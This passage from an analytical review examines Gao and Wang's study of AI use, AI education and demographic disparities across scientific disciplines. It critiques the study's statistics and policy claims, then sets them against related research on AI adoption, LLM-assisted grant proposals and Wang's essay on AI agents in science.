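| Potential AI benefit score | 0.609 (P = 0.009) | 0.263 (P = 0.363) | –0.310 to 0.697 |

They conclude that in most disciplines, the level of AI education doesn't match how much the discipline could benefit from AI. This result also holds under some other measures of AI education.

These figures don't establish that teaching follows use less closely outside the computational disciplines. With only 14 disciplines, a correlation has to reach about 0.53 to be significant at the 5% level, so 0.493 narrowly misses. The confidence interval for the correlation with use includes zero, but it also includes 0.694, the correlation for all 17 disciplines. Removing the three disciplines with the highest use also narrows the range of the data, which tends to lower a correlation even if the underlying relationship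 stays the same.

More fundamentally, a correlation between teaching and need can't show a shortage of training. If every discipline taught exactly a tenth of the AI its researchers needed, the correlation would be perfect, yet every discipline would teach too little. Finding a shortage requires a standard for how much teaching is enough, and Gao and Wang don't propose one.

Some public statements about the study claim more than the data support. In Northwestern University's *Northwestern study measures benefits of AI in research, reveals potential disparities*, Gao says that investment in AI education has not kept pace with AI's benefits. That claim is about change over time, but the correlations compare disciplines. Kellogg Insight reports that scientists in most disciplines lack the skills to use AI correctly, but the researchers did not test anyone's skills.

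Syllabi also miss much of how scientists learn. If a biology student takes machine learning in the computer science department, the syllabus counts toward computer science. Online courses, software tutorials and help from a labmate don't appear in the data, and a practical programming course may assign no research papers.

Informal learning has probably become more important since 2018, when using AI in research usually meant training a model. Researchers can now start using a chatbot without reading AI papers, although using one well is harder. PolicyViz (2026) reported on an April and May 2026 survey of 322 members of the Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management, in which nearly two-thirds of researchers used general-purpose AI tools in their work every week.

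### Collaboration as a substitute

Scientists without AI skills can work with someone who has them. To see how common this is, Gao and Wang examine multi-author AI papers from 1980 to 2019 in disciplines other than computer science. They assign each researcher to the discipline in which that person has published most. They count computer scientists as AI researchers, and anyone else as a domain expert if the paper is in that person's own discipline.

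| Authors of AI papers outside computer science | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Domain experts without computer scientists | 42.1% |
| Domain experts with computer scientists | 32.6% |
| Computer scientists without domain experts | 21.6% |
| Neither | 3.7% |

Joint papers make up a larger share in disciplines that use more AI (r = 0.841) and in those with more potential to use it (r = 0.802). The share has also grown, rising in engineering from 21% in 1990 to 44% in 2019. Gao and Wang infer that domain experts increasingly rely on outside AI expertise, and that collaboration may be an important way to spread AI through science.

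However, the most common kind of AI paper has no computer scientist among its authors. Some of the domain experts who wrote these papers must have learned the methods themselves or had help from people they didn't list as authors, so their disciplines have more AI skill than one would infer from their syllabi. The correlation between collaborating with computer scientists and using AI is also hard to interpret. Mathematics and engineering rank high on both, but their subject matter is close to computer science, which could explain both the collaboration and the AI use.

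### Women and underrepresented minorities

Gao and Wang also examine who stands to benefit from AI. They use the 2017 Survey of Doctorate Recipients, which covers people with US research doctorates, to find the share of women and of underrepresented minorities (Black, Hispanic, Native American, Alaska Native and Pacific Islander scientists) in 15 disciplines. Disciplines with a higher share of women have lower scores for both AI use (r = –0.555) and potential (r = –0.593). The correlations are stronger for underrepresented minorities, at –0.734 for use and –0.711 for potential. All four are statistically significant.

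Gao and Wang write that the average score for Black scientists is 78% less than that for white scientists in AI use and 86% less in AI potential. These figures can hardly be right. Disciplines differ much less in potential than in use, so the gap in potential should be smaller, and an 86% gap would require Black scientists to work almost entirely in the lowest-scoring disciplines. They probably meant that Black scientists' scores are 78% and 86% of white scientists' scores, which would make them 22% and 14% lower.

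All of these results are averages over disciplines. Each scientist receives the score of their discipline, so the comparison shows which disciplines women and minority scientists work in, not whether they use AI less than colleagues in the same discipline. Gao and Wang call the pattern "somewhat expected", since men dominate technical fields.

In the separate career-level analysis, which follows individuals, the rise in hit papers after a researcher's first AI paper tends to be smaller for women and underrepresented minorities. This is closer to evidence of unequal benefit, but hit papers are measured by citations, so the gap could come from how other scientists cite these researchers as well as from what AI does for their work.

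### What they recommend

In the article, Gao and Wang suggest more AI training across disciplines. They expect this would help each discipline develop its own expertise and benefit sooner from new advances. They also favor collaboration between domain experts and AI researchers. To reduce the disparities, they call for broader participation among professors in AI-related fields, and for more funding and educational programs for women and underrepresented groups in those fields.

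Wang gives similar advice in *Quantifying the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research*, a two-page policy brief for the National Network for Critical Technology Assessment, a network of US researchers. He sees a "critical need" to redesign curricula to teach more AI skills, or to make it easier for scientists to work with AI experts in other departments. The brief uses an earlier version of the data, with 87.6 million publications and 5.3 million syllabi. Its section headed "Options and Trade-offs" gives no drawbacks for either option and no reason to prefer one over the other.

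Neither document estimates the return on spending in any field. That would require knowing the cost of a course, a post or a grant and its effect on research, and the study measures neither. Many fields with high potential AI benefit scores already use AI heavily, so the score alone doesn't show where money would do the most good. Wang presented the matter to Kellogg Insight as an open question: "What kinds of levers in science policy might address this?"

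### Other evidence on what limits AI use

*Drivers and Barriers of AI Adoption and Use in Scientific Research* (2023), an earlier study, suggests that colleagues matter a great deal to whether a scientist adopts AI. Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier studied 23,918 scientists outside computer science who published their first AI paper between 2012 and 2020. They matched each one with a scientist who had started publishing in the same field and year but never published an AI paper, then compared the two groups' earlier collaborators, institutions and publications.

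A scientist's past co-authors were a better predictor of AI adoption than their institution or individual traits. According to the coefficients, scientists with twice as many AI-experienced co-authors had roughly 70% higher odds of adopting AI. (Bianchini and colleagues report 130% higher odds for only 10% more such co-authors, but they incorrectly converted the coefficient of a logarithmic variable.) The odds were also 80% higher at institutions in the top tenth for AI specialization. Having a high-performance computer on site made no significant difference overall once the model included the other factors, though it seemed to matter in chemistry and medicine.

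Bianchini and colleagues argue that these contacts give scientists a rough idea of what AI can do for their own field, which is simpler than technical skill. If they are right, an informal talk by a colleague might achieve more than a new degree requirement. But they didn't measure courses, so their results can't show that training is unimportant. Scientists were also more likely to adopt AI if they had co-authors who were publishing for the first time, and the researchers think this is because younger scientists have better computational training. Reverse causation is also possible, since scientists who already want to work with large datasets may seek out colleagues who know AI.

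Only about 54% of researchers who published a first AI paper went on to publish another. Those with more computer scientists as co-authors on the first paper were less likely to do so, with odds about 10% lower for three computer scientists than for none. This difference is small, but it is the authors' most useful evidence for judging the advice on collaboration. It suggests that domain experts can publish an AI paper with computer scientists without learning to use AI on their own, in which case collaboration may not fully replace training.

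Training has a more modest role in researchers' own accounts. *Who uses AI in research, and for what?* (Chugunova, Harhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of researchers at two large German organizations, the Max Planck Society and the Fraunhofer Society. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's summary, *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* (2025), covers 6,215 researchers who responded in June 2024. Asked for their top two reasons for not using AI more, 17.6% named legal uncertainty, 17.4% a lack of knowledge and 16.6% a lack of suitable tools. A course could help with the lack of knowledge, but the other two problems require clear rules and better software.

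The same survey tested prompting skill by showing researchers a picture of a visual phenomenon and asking them to write a prompt that would get a language model to identify it. A prompt counted as successful if at least one of ten attempts produced the right answer or a suggestion to upload the picture. Only 21.0% succeeded, and those with training in prompting or AI tools did much better. People who sign up for training may be more skilled or more interested to begin with, so training may not explain the whole difference. Still, the test is more direct evidence of a skills gap than a count of syllabus references.

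The survey also compares individual men and women. Chugunova and colleagues found that women used AI less than men for research, and that differences in familiarity, rather than ability or negative beliefs about AI, largely accounted for the gap. Women who used the tools found them just as helpful as men did. These findings support programs that give women early experience with AI, though not specifically the funding for AI-related fields that Gao and Wang propose.

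The benefits of more training could also be uneven. In *Translating AI into scientific impact* (July 2026), Tan, Chen and Bu examined 12.8 million papers outside computer science from 360 institutions with an established record in AI research. They measured how many AI papers each one cited and how often other scientists cited it within five years. Papers with at least one AI reference received about 6.5% more citations than comparable papers without one, but the pattern differed by field. In engineering, citing any AI paper was associated with more citations, while a higher share of AI references was associated with fewer. A higher share was also associated with fewer citations in economics and materials science.

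Tan and colleagues report that the gain from a higher share of AI references was largest at institutions with intermediate AI capability. The evidence for this is weak, because their one-sided tests comparing intermediate and leading institutions mostly gave P values between 0.05 and 0.17. They recommend training and funding that fit each field's research needs, along with shared technical services and staff who connect AI specialists with domain researchers. They warn that uniform incentives could lead scientists to add AI for show. Like Gao and Wang, they measure citations and not the effect of any program, so their work gives reason to doubt a single policy for all fields but doesn't show which fields to fund.

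### Wang's work on grant proposals and AI agents

Wang's research complicates the case for more AI use. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined AI in grant writing. Wang was senior author of the study, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The researchers obtained about 1,600 confidential proposals to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and 4,100 to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from two large US universities. These include rejected proposals, which public records leave out. They also analyzed about 131,000 public awards from the two agencies.

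The researchers estimated how much of an abstract a language model had written or revised by comparing the abstract's vocabulary with that of abstracts from 2021 and of GPT-3.5 rewrites of those 2021 abstracts. They compared proposals by the same investigator, so lasting differences in talent or writing style between scientists could not affect the results. They also controlled for field, year and the amount of money requested.

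At the NIH, proposals with high AI involvement (the 75th percentile) had a success rate about four percentage points higher than those with low involvement (the 25th percentile). There was no significant difference at the NSF, although the smaller number of proposals makes a modest effect harder to detect. NIH awards with high involvement also led to about 5% more publications in the first year or two, but to no significant increase in highly cited ones. NSF awards showed no such increase in publications.

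At both agencies, proposals and awards with more AI involvement were closer in content to what the agency had funded the year before. Awards with high AI involvement were about five percentile points less distinctive than those with low involvement at the NSF, and about four points less at the NIH. To check whether AI only makes abstracts sound alike, Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021. The rewrites were almost exactly as distinctive as the originals, so the difference seems to lie in the ideas.

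It is less clear whether AI caused the difference. Times Higher Education made that claim in its headline, *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026), but Qian and colleagues describe only correlations. Investigators may use language models mainly for safe, incremental proposals and write the adventurous ones without them. The confidential proposals also come from only two universities, and the team analyzed only the abstracts of proposals and awards.

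The direct AI use score is meant to measure the use of AI as a research method, which is different from writing a proposal with a chatbot. The results are still relevant to funding policy. Qian and colleagues suggest that much of the early gain from language models may come from faster communication, while data collection and experiments remain as slow as before. A funder that promoted AI use in general could therefore get more polished applications for familiar projects but few additional discoveries. Similarly, Hao and colleagues found that AI papers benefit the scientists who write them but cover a narrower range of topics.

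In the *Nature* essay *AI agents are 'aeroplanes for the mind'*, Wang (2026) argues against making complete automation the main goal and wants systems that preserve "creativity, responsibility and surprise". The title adapts Steve Jobs's description of the computer as a bicycle for the mind. In this comparison, agents are like aeroplanes, which are faster than bicycles but harder to control and far more dangerous when they crash.

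Wang draws on his team's experience building SciSciGPT, a set of agents for statistical analysis and other tasks in the science of science. Kellogg Insight's *Aeroplanes for the mind* (2026) describes his proposal as a "pilot-in-command" model, in which a researcher directs a crew of agents and remains accountable for the results. Wang warns there that fast science without reflection "risks converging on mistakes at scale", and says AI's long-run value will depend partly on how differently agents think from one another.

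The essay is consistent with the earlier call for training but implies a different kind. The 2024 study measures AI education by how many AI publications students read. A researcher who directs AI agents also needs to recognize a wrong analysis that looks right, which takes knowledge of the field as much as knowledge of AI.
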